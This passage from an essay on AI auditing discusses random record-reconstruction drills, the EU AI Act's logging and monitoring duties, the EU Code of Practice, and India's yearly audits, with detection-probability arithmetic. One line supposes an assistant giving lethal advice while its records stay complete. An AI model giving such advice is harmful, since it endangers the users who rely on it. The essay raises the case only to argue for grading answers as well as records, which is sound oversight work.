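The auditors should draw the case at random, because a company that chooses its own case will choose one with a complete file. A single drill takes little work but is unlikely to expose gaps in the records. If the company can't reconstruct 10% of its conversations, one drill has a 10% chance of revealing this, and twelve monthly drills have a 72% chance. The drill tests only the records. The company could produce a perfect file for a conversation in which the assistant gave lethal advice, so an engineer should grade the assistant's answer while the file is open.

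### What rules require

For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires automatic event logs and monitoring after the system goes on the market. Monitoring comes closer to measurement than logging does, because the provider has to track how the system performs in use, but the Act sets no numerical limit comparable to the appliance company's 1%. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An assistant that answers questions about cookers would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

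ETSI presents its specification as a way to meet the Act's monitoring duties. A company that followed the specification would measure more than the Act specifies, but would still choose most of the metrics itself.

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, signatories have to decide who is responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, document this, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The assessor can be an employee or an outside firm. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets but raises more doubts about independence. A signatory could satisfy this part of the Code by assessing only its procedures, without running a new test on any model.

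California is still considering standards for AI audits, and India's new data-protection rules illustrate the risk of a standard that sets only the timetable. Darapaneni and colleagues report that the rules require the most significant holders of personal data to have an independent audit every year, and point out that the detection rate of each audit matters more than the yearly cycle. If each audit has only a 5% chance of finding a lasting fault, there is about a 60% chance that the fault will remain after ten years of audits done on time.
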